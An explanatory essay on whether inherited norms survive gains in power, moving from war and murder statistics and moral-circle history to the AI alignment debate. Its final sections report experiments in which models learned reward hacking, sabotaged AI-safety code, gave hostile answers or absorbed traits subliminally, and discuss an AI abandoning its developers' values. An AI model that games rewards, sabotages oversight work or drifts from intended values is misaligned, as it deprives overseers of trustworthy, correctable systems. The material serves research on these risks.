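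Old death tolls are very uncertain. Historians often say that the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people, partly because the tax census recorded far fewer people afterwards, but the rebellion may also have left fewer officials to count them. Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be a tenth of that. They found that varying the estimates or leaving out some wars hardly affected their main results.

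In *Only the dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked separately at how often conflicts start and how deadly they become. He found that states started conflicts more and more often for nearly two centuries, then less often after the Cold War. He found no decline in how readily a small war grows into a huge one. He estimates that if states continue to fight 50 wars per century, there is about a 13% chance of a war in the next hundred years that kills more than 1% of the world's population in battle, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). That would be at least 70 million people.

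Braumoeller attributes the growth of wars to leaders who don't want to lose. Each decision to continue fighting may seem reasonable and even reversible at the time, but together these decisions can produce a catastrophe that nobody intended. A norm against starting large wars would do little to prevent this, because leaders often think they are starting small ones.

### Looking for a turning point

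Other statisticians have found signs of a change. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) analysed 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007 and looked for the year that best divided them into two groups with different distributions of battle deaths. They concluded that 1950 was the most likely turning point and that wars after it tended to be less deadly.

Their result can be compatible with Clauset's. He counted large wars, of which there were only 24, while Nygård and colleagues used the sizes of all 95 wars. Suppose that a typical war killed 10,000 soldiers before 1950 and 5,000 afterwards, but the chance of a war growing into a world war stayed at one in fifty. A method that uses every war could detect the drop in deaths, which a count of large wars could easily miss.

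The date of the change is less certain. An earlier version of the analysis pointed to 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Hjort told the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon that the turning point could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War, but that the periods before and after it clearly differed. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) searched for several turning points instead of one. The University of York reports that this study found improvements in the 1830s and in the past 30 years. The university's researchers suggest that United Nations peacekeeping may explain the recent improvement.

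This uncertainty makes it hard to identify a cause. A change in 1945 might be due to nuclear weapons or the United Nations, and a change around 1990 to the end of the Cold War. Nobody has a good explanation for a change in the 1830s.

### The deaths counted in 2025

All these studies ended before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) publishes yearly counts of deaths in organised violence, which includes battles, fights between armed groups such as drug cartels, and massacres of civilians. Pettersson and Öberg (2020), in *Organized violence, 1989–2019*, reported nearly 75,600 deaths for 2019. Yearly totals since then have been much higher.

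| Year | Deaths in organised violence | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 75,600 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 310,000 | 3.9 |
| 2023 | 154,000 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 188,000 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 244,600 | 3.0 |

The totals for 2022 and 2023 come from *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues, 2024), and the total for 2024 from the research institute PRIO. For 2025, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946. Thirteen of them each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992. Eight of the 65 were between states, up from two in 2023, and these included fighting between India and Pakistan and between Iran and Israel.

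The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of all battle deaths worldwide. Armed groups and governments also killed about 76,500 civilians in deliberate attacks, more than five times as many as in 2024. Most of the increase came from massacres after a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Only 2022 and 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide, were deadlier overall in records that go back to 1989.

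These numbers are still small by the standards of the world wars. Soldiers' deaths alone averaged about 120 per 100,000 people worldwide a year during the Second World War, forty times the rate for all organised violence in 2025. But under a power law we would expect many years like 2025 between world wars, so the comparison doesn't show that the danger of another one has passed.

### Murder in Europe

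Murder is much easier to study statistically than war. A single murder can't escalate until it kills millions, as a war can, so a long decline in murder rates is very unlikely to be luck. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner 2003) combines hundreds of local estimates from medieval and early modern Europe with later national statistics. The average murder rates it gives for several regions of western Europe fall sharply over time.

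| Century | Killings per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| 13th–14th | 32 |
| 15th | 41 |
| 16th | 19 |
| 17th | 11 |
| 18th | 3.2 |
| 19th | 2.6 |
| 20th | 1.4 |

The medieval figures are rough because population estimates are uncertain and some killings never reached a court. Historians count the killings in court and coroners' records and divide the total by an estimate of the local population. Two killings a year in a town of 7,000 give a rate of 29 per 100,000, but if the town had only 5,000 people, the rate was 40.

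Better medicine explains part of the decline, because many people who died of stab wounds in 1350 would survive today. But even if modern doctors could have saved half of the victims, the medieval rate would have been 16 instead of 32, still more than eleven times the twentieth-century rate. The decline also appears in several countries with different records, though it came later in Italy than in England.

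This decline is the best supported of those Pinker describes. It is good evidence for sufficiency, since Europeans became much less likely to kill one another while pistols became cheaper and more reliable. But it covers only one part of the world. Honduras had more than 80 murders per 100,000 people in 2011, about twice Eisner's average for fifteenth-century Europe.

### Stronger states or different norms?

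Pinker gives states much of the credit. Without reliable courts, a man whose brother has been murdered may feel he must take revenge so that his enemies don't think they can safely attack his family. The murderer's relatives may then retaliate. A government that punishes murderers removes much of the reason for revenge. Honduras fits this explanation, since its police and courts solved few murders and gangs controlled many neighbourhoods.

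Duelling shows that a strong state was not always enough to end a violent custom. English law treated killing someone in a duel as murder long before gentlemen gave up duelling in the mid-nineteenth century. But juries seldom convicted duellists, and a man who refused a challenge could lose his reputation. The practice ended only when people of the duellists' own class came to find it ridiculous or wrong.

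Violence in the United States is also hard to explain by the strength of government alone. The murder rate doubled between 1960 and 1980, from about 5 to about 10 per 100,000, although the government had not become weaker in any obvious way. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen (1996) found that white men in the South killed each other over arguments more often than white men in the North did. They attributed this to a culture of honour that had developed where herders could not rely on the law to protect their animals. If they are right, weak government helped create the norm, and the norm outlasted the conditions that had made it useful.

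The decline in murder probably needed both courts and a change in values. Courts made it less necessary for a man to defend his honour by force, and people gradually stopped admiring those who did. The change in values counts against fidelity, because a fourteenth-century nobleman would have thought his peaceful descendants cowardly.

Stronger states don't explain a decline in war nearly as well, because the taxes and officials that helped governments catch murderers also let them raise armies of millions. If states had made people more humane towards enemies, we would expect more complex societies to spare civilians more often. But the cross-cultural study *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* found little connection.

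Braumoeller instead attributes changes in how often states start conflicts to *international orders*, sets of shared expectations that let countries work together. The Western alliance since 1945 is an example. These orders consist partly of norms, so norms have a role in his explanation even though he doubts that humanitarian values brought peace. But he finds that orders keep the peace mainly among their own members and make war between rival orders, such as the Western and Soviet blocs, more likely. Orders also break down eventually, and in 2019 he thought the Western order was already showing signs of breaking down.

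## Evidence that moral concern has widened

The review article *Moral progress* reports that the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell also credit stronger states with most of the fall in Europe's murder rate. To find out whether people also came to care more about strangers, we need to know whose interests they thought they had to consider.

The *moral circle* of a person or society is the set of beings whose interests they consider morally important. The historian William Lecky argued in 1869 that this circle had widened over time. He was trying to explain why people of different periods judged the same act, such as gladiators killing each other for sport, so differently. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where he argued that altruism began with helping relatives and that reasoning then extended it to strangers and eventually to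 animals.

Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, define a widening as a community giving more moral consideration to beings that it used to give less than full consideration. This definition doesn't require the change to be an improvement, so people who disagree about whether rivers deserve rights can still agree that a country has granted them. Anthis and Paez also distinguish the moral circle people report from the one their choices imply. Laws fall between the two, because passing a law takes more effort than answering a survey but doesn't guarantee that anyone obeys it.

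### What people say

Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, devised a way to measure how widely people say their moral concern extends. Participants place each of 30 beings and things, from relatives to plants, in one of four zones. An item scores 3 in the inner zone, which means the participant feels personally responsible for its welfare, and 0 outside the boundary. The maximum total is 90.

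In the first study, 117 Americans scored 44 on average. Family and friends ranked first, followed by other members of the participant's own group, admired people, stigmatised people and outsiders. Intelligent animals ranked below all of these, and villains came last, below plants. In later studies, people with higher scores were more likely to say they would sacrifice their lives for others, and they volunteered more.

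Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave 6,665 people at 41 universities, with an average age of 22, the same test of how wide their circles of moral concern were. The country a person lived in explained only about 4% of the variation in scores. People in richer or more democratic countries did not have clearly wider circles. People who were more trusting than others in their country had slightly wider circles, though this might be because people who care about strangers find it easier to trust them.

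If wealth and technology reliably widened people's concern, richer countries should score higher on the test. The result counts somewhat against that idea, but university students in poor countries are often much better off than their compatriots, which could hide a difference between countries. The test is also too new to show a trend. The World Values Survey goes back to 1981, but countries' values about tolerance have grown less alike since then.

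### Abolition and legal equality

The law provides clearer evidence of change. Slavery was legal in most large societies for most of recorded history. In 1791, enslaved people in Haiti began the revolt that won their freedom. Britain freed the slaves in most of its empire from 1834, and France followed in 1848, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981.

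The historian Seymour Drescher found that the British slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament banned it in 1807. Anthis and Paez cite him and conclude that a moral campaign did more than economics to end the trade. Laws against slavery would be weak evidence of wider concern if slavery had become unprofitable, but giving up a profitable trade is good evidence of a norm, just as leaving a useful weapon unused is.

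Parliament's concern for the people it freed had limits. It paid £20 million to compensate slaveholders and nothing to the enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners without wages until 1838. Forced labour also continues illegally, and the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people, about one in 300, were in it in 2021. This is still a very large improvement if the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is right that about 95% of the world's people once worked under some form of compulsion, such as serfdom or debt bondage.

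Women gained legal equality later and unevenly. New Zealand let women vote in national elections in 1893 and Turkey in 1934, but Switzerland, one of the richest and most technically advanced countries, did so only in 1971. How early a country acquired new technology is therefore a poor guide to how early it changed its laws.

### A hundred billion animals

Farming is the strongest evidence against a general widening of moral concern. Anthis and Paez estimate that more than 100 billion domestic animals are alive at any time, mainly chickens and fish raised for food. They report that about 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms. Breeders have made chickens grow so fast that some collapse under their own weight.

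According to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughtered about 6.6 billion chickens in 1961 and more than 70 billion a year by the early 2020s. The number per person rose from about two to about nine, so population growth explains only part of the increase. New know-how made the rest possible. For example, farmers could not keep chickens indoors all year until scientists discovered vitamin D in the 1920s, because birds without sunlight or the vitamin developed weak bones.

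In one survey, 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort about as much as humans do, but the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarians has stayed at about 5–6% since 1999. The law is inconsistent too. Britain banned cruelty to cattle in 1822 and the European Union banned the barest cages for hens from 2012, but the American law that requires humane slaughter does not cover chickens.

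Anthis and Paez conclude that the circle implied by people's choices has clearly narrowed if we include these animals. But people's concern may have stayed about as low as before while their power over animals grew. Farmers in 1800 also killed chickens without much regret, and they might have packed them into sheds if they had known how to keep them alive there. In either case, norms did not restrain the new power, so factory farming counts against sufficiency.

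How heavily the killing of 70 billion chickens each year counts against the claim that moral concern has widened depends on how much a chicken matters. It is no failure of moral concern to someone who thinks animals have no moral standing, but anyone who gives a chicken even a hundredth of the moral weight of a human being would have to count those deaths as equivalent to the deaths of 700 million people.

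### Groups that lost their standing

German Jews gained full legal equality across Germany in 1871. In 1935 the Nazi government took away their citizenship, and from 1941 it organised the murder of about six million Jews from across Europe. German scientists had won more Nobel Prizes by 1933 than scientists from any other country, so scientific skill did not protect people whom the state had excluded from moral concern. Railways and modern record-keeping helped officials find victims and transport them, but genocide doesn't require advanced technology, and many of the killers in Rwanda used machetes.

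Anthis and Paez think it unlikely that groups such as women or people of colour will lose the standing they have gained. The German case suggests more caution, since Jews there had legal equality for only 64 years. In the early 1930s, Germany had economic and political turmoil that made people feel threatened, and demagogues who persuaded them that they were. Buchanan and Powell argue that moral circles contract under either condition.

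Anthis and Paez also suggest that concern for one group encourages concern for others. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, helped found the first society against cruelty to animals. Psychologists have found that people who place humans far above animals tend to be more prejudiced against other races. But sympathy for one group doesn't always spread to another. In 1933 the Nazi government passed one of the strictest animal protection laws of its time while it was driving Jews out of public life.

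Other losses of moral concern are less alarming. Many people now care less about the wishes of dead ancestors or about offending spirits, and European courts no longer try pigs for murder. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer regards many such contractions as progress. He also notes that aristocrats lost their elevated standing when Germany abolished noble privileges in 1919, which few people now regret. We therefore can't tell whether a society has improved by counting who has gained or lost moral concern.

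### Why concern might widen

Sauer thinks several causes work together. One is material surplus, because people with more to spare less often have to choose between feeding their children and helping strangers. The historian Ian Morris goes further and argues that a society's source of energy shapes its values. In his account, hunter-gatherers valued equality but tolerated violence, farmers accepted hierarchy but tolerated less violence, and people who burn fossil fuels favour both equality and peace. This describes a broad pattern, but three stages are too few to explain particular cases, such as Switzerland's long delay in letting women vote.

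Growing groups and trade may also widen concern, because people who depend on strangers have reasons to treat them fairly. But this mainly helps people who have something to offer. European merchants traded with African rulers for centuries, but this did not protect the captives they bought from them. Animals such as chickens have nothing to trade, so trade gives people no such reason to treat them fairly.

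Singer gives more weight to argument. Sauer retells the story of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis. A village mother took him in after realising that he did not differ in any important way from her son. Campaigners can make the same appeal to a whole society by asking why people abroad deserve so much less than people at home.

The philosopher Michael Huemer objects that logic alone can't take us from concern for our own tribe to concern for everyone. The argument also needs the premise that belonging to the tribe makes no moral difference, and someone can reject that premise without contradicting himself. Even if he accepts it, he could become consistent by treating his own tribe worse instead of treating outsiders better.

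Some statistical evidence supports the view that arguments change moral opinion. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, studied 33 moral issues using surveys from 94 societies. They found that opinion tended to move towards the side that was easier to defend by appealing to harm, fairness or liberty. This trend was stronger in societies that relied more on such arguments. The finding fits Singer's view, but societies may have come to care more about harm and liberty for some other reason, such as greater security, and the arguments may have become persuasive as a result.

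Anderson doubts that argument did much to end slavery. When abolitionists quoted the golden rule, slaveholders argued that it was compatible with inequality. They answered objections to chains and beatings by pointing out that soldiers and children were also punished harshly. In her view, protest, boycotts and resistance achieved more, especially when black people demanded respect instead of pity. For example, a large uprising in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not continue.

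Sauer adds that reformers had to show that a society could survive without forced labour, and he thinks the free workers of Jamaica helped to show this. The example is weaker than he suggests. Jamaica's sugar production fell sharply after emancipation, while planters in Cuba prospered with slaves, and defenders of slavery cited the comparison to support it. Emancipation showed that free people could support themselves, but only someone who already cared about them would count that as a success.

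### What technology contributed

Sauer reports that some economists think washing machines and other appliances helped liberate women by reducing housework. This may well explain part of the growth in women's paid work, but it can't explain why women won the vote in New Zealand or the United States, because few households had these machines at the time. Technology may have made it easier for women to use rights they had already won by other means.

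British abolitionists printed thousands of copies of a diagram that showed captives packed into the slave ship *Brooks*, and in 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade. The campaign would have been much harder without cheap printing and good roads. But printing presses had existed for more than three centuries by then, and slaveholders published pamphlets too, so printing alone does not explain why the abolitionists won.

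During the same years, the cotton gin made slavery more profitable in the American South. Ships, railways and antibiotics also let people do far more harm to those they did not care about, while newspapers and greater wealth gave reformers better opportunities. The harm could grow as soon as somebody found a new technique profitable, but reform usually had to wait for people to organise, which took more than two centuries for the Atlantic slave trade.

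### Misleading impressions

Many people would reject the idea of moral progress because they think morality is declining. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 how morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said it had declined. The results were similar in 59 other countries.

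Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at surveys that asked people about the present, such as whether others had treated them with respect the day before. More than four million people answered such questions between 1965 and 2020, and their answers did not get worse over time. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people perceive a moral decline because they hear mostly about bad behaviour in the present and forget past bad behaviour more readily than good.

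In surveys, everyday kindness seems to have stayed about the same. This is a good reason to distrust a general feeling that morality is collapsing, but it isn't evidence of progress. The questions don't cover the treatment of foreigners or animals. People may also have raised their standards, in which case kindness could have improved even though the answers stayed the same. When pollsters asked about particular groups, 59% of Americans said the treatment of African Americans had improved, and about half said the same of disabled people and gay people.

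People can also see progress where there is none, because they judge the past by the values of their own time. Suppose a society's values shift by one unit each century in a random direction. After n centuries they will typically be about √n units from where they started, so values from one century ago will differ from today's by about one unit, those from four centuries ago by two, and those from nine centuries ago by three. A historian who judges each period by its distance from today's values will conclude that the society has been approaching the truth for centuries, even though its values changed at random. A medieval historian could have reached the same conclusion by measuring earlier periods against the values of his own time.

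Random changes in values don't explain abolition very well, because we would then expect many countries to have made slavery legal again. France did so in 1802, but few others did. But countries did not act independently, since Britain used its navy and treaties to press others to give up the slave trade. A steady trend also shows only that values changed in a consistent direction, which a medieval bishop might consider decline.

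### Did people abandon old values or apply them better?

The widening of moral concern is evidence that values were not passed down faithfully, because people gave up some of what their ancestors believed. Even if this change was good, the more concern widened, the less reason there is to expect a particular set of values to last.

One reply is that people kept their old values and applied them more consistently, which fits some cases well. Opponents of votes for women often said that keeping women out of politics protected them. Sauer points out that anyone who sincerely believed this had to reconsider when it turned out that women without political rights were more exposed to abuse. Such opponents could change their minds about the vote without changing their values, because they had been wrong only about the facts.

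Slavery fits the reply less well. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, told an audience in New York State that the country was betraying the principles of its Declaration of Independence, which held that all men are created equal. He wanted Americans to keep the principle and give up slavery. Senator Calhoun saw the same conflict but defended slavery, and in 1848 he told the Senate that the principle was false. Both men were consistent, and Douglass's view prevailed more because the Union won the Civil War than because of logic.

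Even if Douglass applied the founders' values faithfully, many of the founders owned slaves and would not have welcomed the result. People who pass on a general principle can't be sure what their descendants will conclude from it. If they pass on narrow rules instead, their descendants will inherit the mistakes in those rules.

Dale and Saad (2024) argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, an AI that simply followed human preferences might cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They also consider arguments that could lead an AI to revise its values. Someone who learns that she believes baobab trees are native to Australia only because a pill caused the belief should stop relying on it, even though it might be true. Some philosophers argue that evolution similarly gave us certain values, including selfishness and a preference for our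 own species, without regard to whether they were correct.

Dale and Saad acknowledge that such arguments are extremely controversial, but an AI might accept them even if they are wrong. It could then stop giving human interests the priority its developers intended. The developers would consider this a failure of alignment, though someone who thinks that favouring one's own species is a prejudice might see a further widening of moral concern.

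## Arguments and experiments on whether AI values survive gains in capability

Soares fears that an AI system could lose its trained values through its own competence, as it would if it gave them up after following a philosophical argument. Dale and Saad suggest using such arguments as test cases, because a system that abandoned its developers' intentions in response to them would probably go wrong in other ways too.

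People have been gaining new powers and hearing new arguments for thousands of years, so the history of their norms may help us predict what will happen to an AI system's values. How much it helps depends on how similar the two cases are.

### How well the comparison fits

| In human history | In AI development | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and values that earlier generations taught | Values that developers train into a system | Children's brains were much like their teachers' brains, but an AI system learns differently |
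| Know-how that grew over many generations | A jump in capability, perhaps within months | Human brains changed little while know-how grew |
| Neighbours and courts that enforced norms | Human oversight | People mostly enforced norms on others of similar power |

The difference in power probably matters most. A hunter who hid his kill had to fear his neighbours, because together they were stronger than he was. Overseers might be less able to punish an AI system that runs as thousands of copies and understands more than they do. The closest human cases are those where one side was far more powerful, such as planters and the people they enslaved, or armies with poison gas and villagers without masks. In these cases, norms often failed to restrain the stronger side, sometimes for centuries.

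Developers also have advantages that parents lack. They can test a system in thousands of invented situations before releasing it, look for signs of its goals inside the network, and retrain it if they don't like what they find.

### Whether culture explains the human leap

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities leapt forward because culture fixed a problem that AI training doesn't have. Animals learn a lot during their lives, but in his account all of it is lost when they die, and only their genes reach the next generation. Once people could teach their children, some of what they had learned outlived them.

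Pope estimates that a brain adjusting itself twice a second over a 20-year generation makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for each one evolution makes. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers have no similar source of untapped learning, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large system. To repeat the human leap, they would have to build a learner whose goals didn't include human values, let it learn billions of times more than the process that shaped it, and leave it unsupervised, which Pope considers obviously reckless.

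He accepts that AI could still advance very quickly, for example if AI systems did AI research. But he expects developers' methods for instilling values to keep working. He considers eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and expects none of the advances to seriously undermine any of the methods.

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, doubts Pope's history. He points out that animals have many ways to pass on what they gain in their lifetimes. For instance, young monkeys can imitate their parents, and beavers leave their dams to their offspring. He argues that if saving one generation's learning was so valuable, it is odd that only humans exploited it. He suggests that something else may have started the leap, such as the appearance of ideas that could spread from brain to brain and improve as they spread. Kulveit concludes that nobody understands what happened well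 enough to rule out something similar in AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes the simpler objection that if human powers had grown slowly and people today were deliberately trying to maximise their genetic fitness, everyone would count this as good news about AI, so the opposite must be at least some evidence of danger. He adds that AI systems that improved their successors would be doing much the same thing as human culture did for later generations. He also notes that the alignment methods Pope lists have worked only on systems of roughly similar ability, while Soares worries about much more capable ones.

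Mowshowitz seems right that the human case is some evidence, but one case with a disputed cause can't be strong evidence. The dispute over culture is also more about how suddenly abilities will grow than about what will happen to values.

On values, Pope separately argues that a Stone Age person and a person today are two systems that learned different things because they grew up in different places, rather than one trained system in two environments. The same is true of many changes in norms. Most people who rejected slavery in 1860 had learned other values as children, rather than starting with a planter's values and losing them.

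A developer who continues to train an existing system is changing the same learner. The nearest human case is an adult whose power suddenly grows, such as a junior officer who seizes control of his country. We can learn little about him from centuries of changing norms. That history is more relevant when developers build each new system from scratch and train it partly on text from older systems.

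### A designer who left for 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* he replaces it with a story about a demigod, Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them a brain that could learn and drives such as a liking for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tested them in Africa, where they behaved as she had hoped, and then left them alone until 2025.

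Ev stands for the programmers who build an advanced AI. The drives she gave people stand for the rewards the programmers design, and a person's lifetime of learning stands for the AI's training. Her long absence stands for AI systems working without people understanding and approving each step. When she returns, she finds people who spend their evenings exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

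Others in the debate, including Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, think Ev should be fairly pleased, because humans have not gone extinct and most still want children. Byrnes replies that we can't say whether she would be pleased, because she is fictional and we can give her whatever goal we like. But he says she would certainly be surprised, and he expects systems that can invent options nobody considered during training to surprise AI developers in the same way.

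The outcome of this story depends largely on Ev's 100,000-year absence. Human parents, priests and neighbours were present and corrected children every day, yet values still changed, as the abandonment of slavery and the new attitudes to premarital sex show. Constant supervision therefore does not guarantee that values are preserved when the supervisors' own values are changing.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

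Beren Millidge reversed Soares's claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that an AI system's grasp of values should extend further than its abilities, because it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about. Checking a proof, for example, is usually easier than finding one. Small children know what they want long before they can get it. When developers train a language model on human preferences, the part that scores its answers is often a small addition to a much larger network. A system that is unsure whether something is good can usually do fine by assuming it is bad, but uncertainty about how to act is harder to deal with.

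Byrnes gives an example that supports Millidge. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows that he is against making one. If developers can give an AI system such preferences, the preferences can cover things that nobody yet knows how to do.

However, a system may understand a value without acting on it. A hunter who shares his meat only because he fears gossip knows what generosity is, and may judge it well in others. Millidge's evidence is mostly about understanding, and he concedes that he does not fully know how to make a system act on values. He also warns that if developers train a capable system too hard against a weaker judge, it might find answers that score well without being good.

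Millidge also claims that very few human problems come from judging bad situations to be good. Slavery counts against this. Calhoun defended it because he judged it good, not because he lacked the means to end it.

### What reality corrects

Byrnes's case for pessimism rests largely on Yudkowsky's point that testing ideas against reality corrects false beliefs but not bad values. Science advances because people generate ideas, keep those that work and build on them. This method works in any field because experiments fail in the same way whoever performs them, but a cruel purpose doesn't make an experiment fail.

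The history of human norms partly supports this. The explorers who prepared nardoo bread wrongly grew weak and died, whatever they believed about the recipe. The townspeople who believed that Jews poisoned wells were not harmed by that belief, and many of their descendants still hated Jews six centuries later. The belief was false and the attitude cruel, so people don't learn to correct every false belief either, only those that hurt the people who act on them.

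Norms can hurt the people who hold them too. A tribe whose members all cheat one another may lose to a tribe that cooperates, so cultural group selection works as a kind of reality check on norms. But it doesn't select against harm to outsiders. Suppose a tribe with a norm of raiding gains 10 cattle a year while its neighbours lose 30, because the raiders kill animals they can't carry off. The region loses 20 cattle a year, but the raiders are richer, and tribes that imitate their most successful neighbour will take up raiding.

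Victims can change this calculation if they can fight back. Britain and Germany both had poison gas in 1939 and neither used it on the other's soldiers, and the enslaved people of Haiti made slavery there impossible to maintain. Nothing comparable to a failed experiment corrects a norm that harms only those who can't retaliate, such as chickens.

If people became much weaker than AI systems, they would be the outsiders. Until then, developers can notice harmful behaviour and retrain the system, a correction that reality doesn't supply. Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree mainly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. Optimists tend to imagine people checking each new idea, as users of chatbots did when he wrote in 2025. He expects developers to build systems that can go on learning and inventing without this help, and he calls the arrival of such systems the sharp left turn.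 He thinks experiments on systems that still depend on people can't show whether values will survive that turn.

A reader of his review replied that progress may be gradual enough for developers to learn from each generation of systems and add what they find missing. Cars became safer in much the same way. This approach would work for AI if early failures were visible and small, as car crashes were.

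### When a bad habit changes the whole character

Experiments on existing systems can at least show how training a model on one task affects the values it shows on others. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extra training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about morality. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. The original model gave almost none.

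In a comparison, the examples contained the same flawed code, but the users said they needed it for a security class. The model did not become hostile. What it learned therefore depended on what the behaviour implied about whoever wrote the code. Similarly, a boy who watches a hunter cheat his neighbours may learn both how to cheat and what kind of man a hunter is.

Such training damages a model's answers to some questions more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly. They also varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well with less damage, but found no strong examples. The results suggest that some of the bad behaviour was easy to bring out from the start, so the training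 did not have to create it.

Values can also pass between systems through material that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls, had it produce lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. Students also picked up hostile behaviour from the numbers produced by a teacher trained on insecure code, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

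This is an extreme case of joint transmission. It goes further than overimitation because no person could see the trait in the numbers. But the trait was passed on only when teacher and student started as the same model or nearly the same one. Apparently the numbers have no meaning of their own, and training on them moves the student's settings towards the teacher's. Developers who train new models on the output of older ones can therefore pass on bad traits, and perhaps good ones, without noticing.

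### Learning to cheat

Developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn *reward hacking*, or scoring well without doing the task, as a programmer does by making a failing test report success. The model then gets better at earning rewards while learning a bad habit, much as players in a public goods game learn to withhold money when doing so earns them more.

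In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that they had given a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. At about the point where the model learned to cheat, it became worse on every measure of misalignment they used. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training afterwards made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some other tasks.

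The researchers largely prevented this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its behaviour elsewhere changed much less. This method, called *inoculation prompting*, resembles the security class in Betley's experiment because it changes what the cheating implies.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly downloadable model, using 103 programming problems whose tests had been altered so that correct programs would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on evaluations that included chances to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Inoculation prompting again prevented most of this increase, although Golechha and colleagues (2026) had found no measurable benefit in the models they tried.

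Jose and Stastny then asked whether developers could protect a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The training seemed to work, since the model described reward hacking favorably in answer to many kinds of question and kept doing so when the researchers argued against it. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than cheating models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Some of the gap existed before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone had made it behave worse on one of the tests.

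An interviewer would have concluded that this model had adopted the new view, but later training affected it as though it hadn't. Developers therefore can't rely on a system's stated values to predict how further training will change its behaviour. Jose and Stastny think that documents can create a new association more easily than they can remove an old one, such as the association between cheating and being bad. In support, they used documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to cheat then expressed those opinions.

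### Becoming more skilled without learning to cheat

These experiments trained models to misbehave or gave them the chance to. Most training is meant only to improve skill, and its effects seem milder. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on mathematics and programming and checked 15 aspects of their behaviour, including truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to accept correction.

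The experiment compared two ways of training. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, and *supervised fine-tuning* trained the models to reproduce worked examples. Under reinforcement learning, the measures moved by an average of 1.53 percentage points. Of 60 comparisons, 47 were equivalent to the original model within a margin of 5 points, and three clearly moved by more than 5 points. Under supervised fine-tuning, the average movement was 4.96 points, and 18 comparisons showed clear movement, some for the better and some for the worse.

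The researchers reduced the changes by penalising a model for answering differently from its original version. With the strongest penalty they tried, the average movement in two of the models fell from 4.68 points to 2.29. But the penalty also undid some improvements, as conformity does in the cultural models.

Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing fidelity directly, and most of the measured behaviour survived reinforcement learning. But the models became only somewhat better at tasks they could already attempt, so the study didn't test whether the behaviour would survive a large increase in power.

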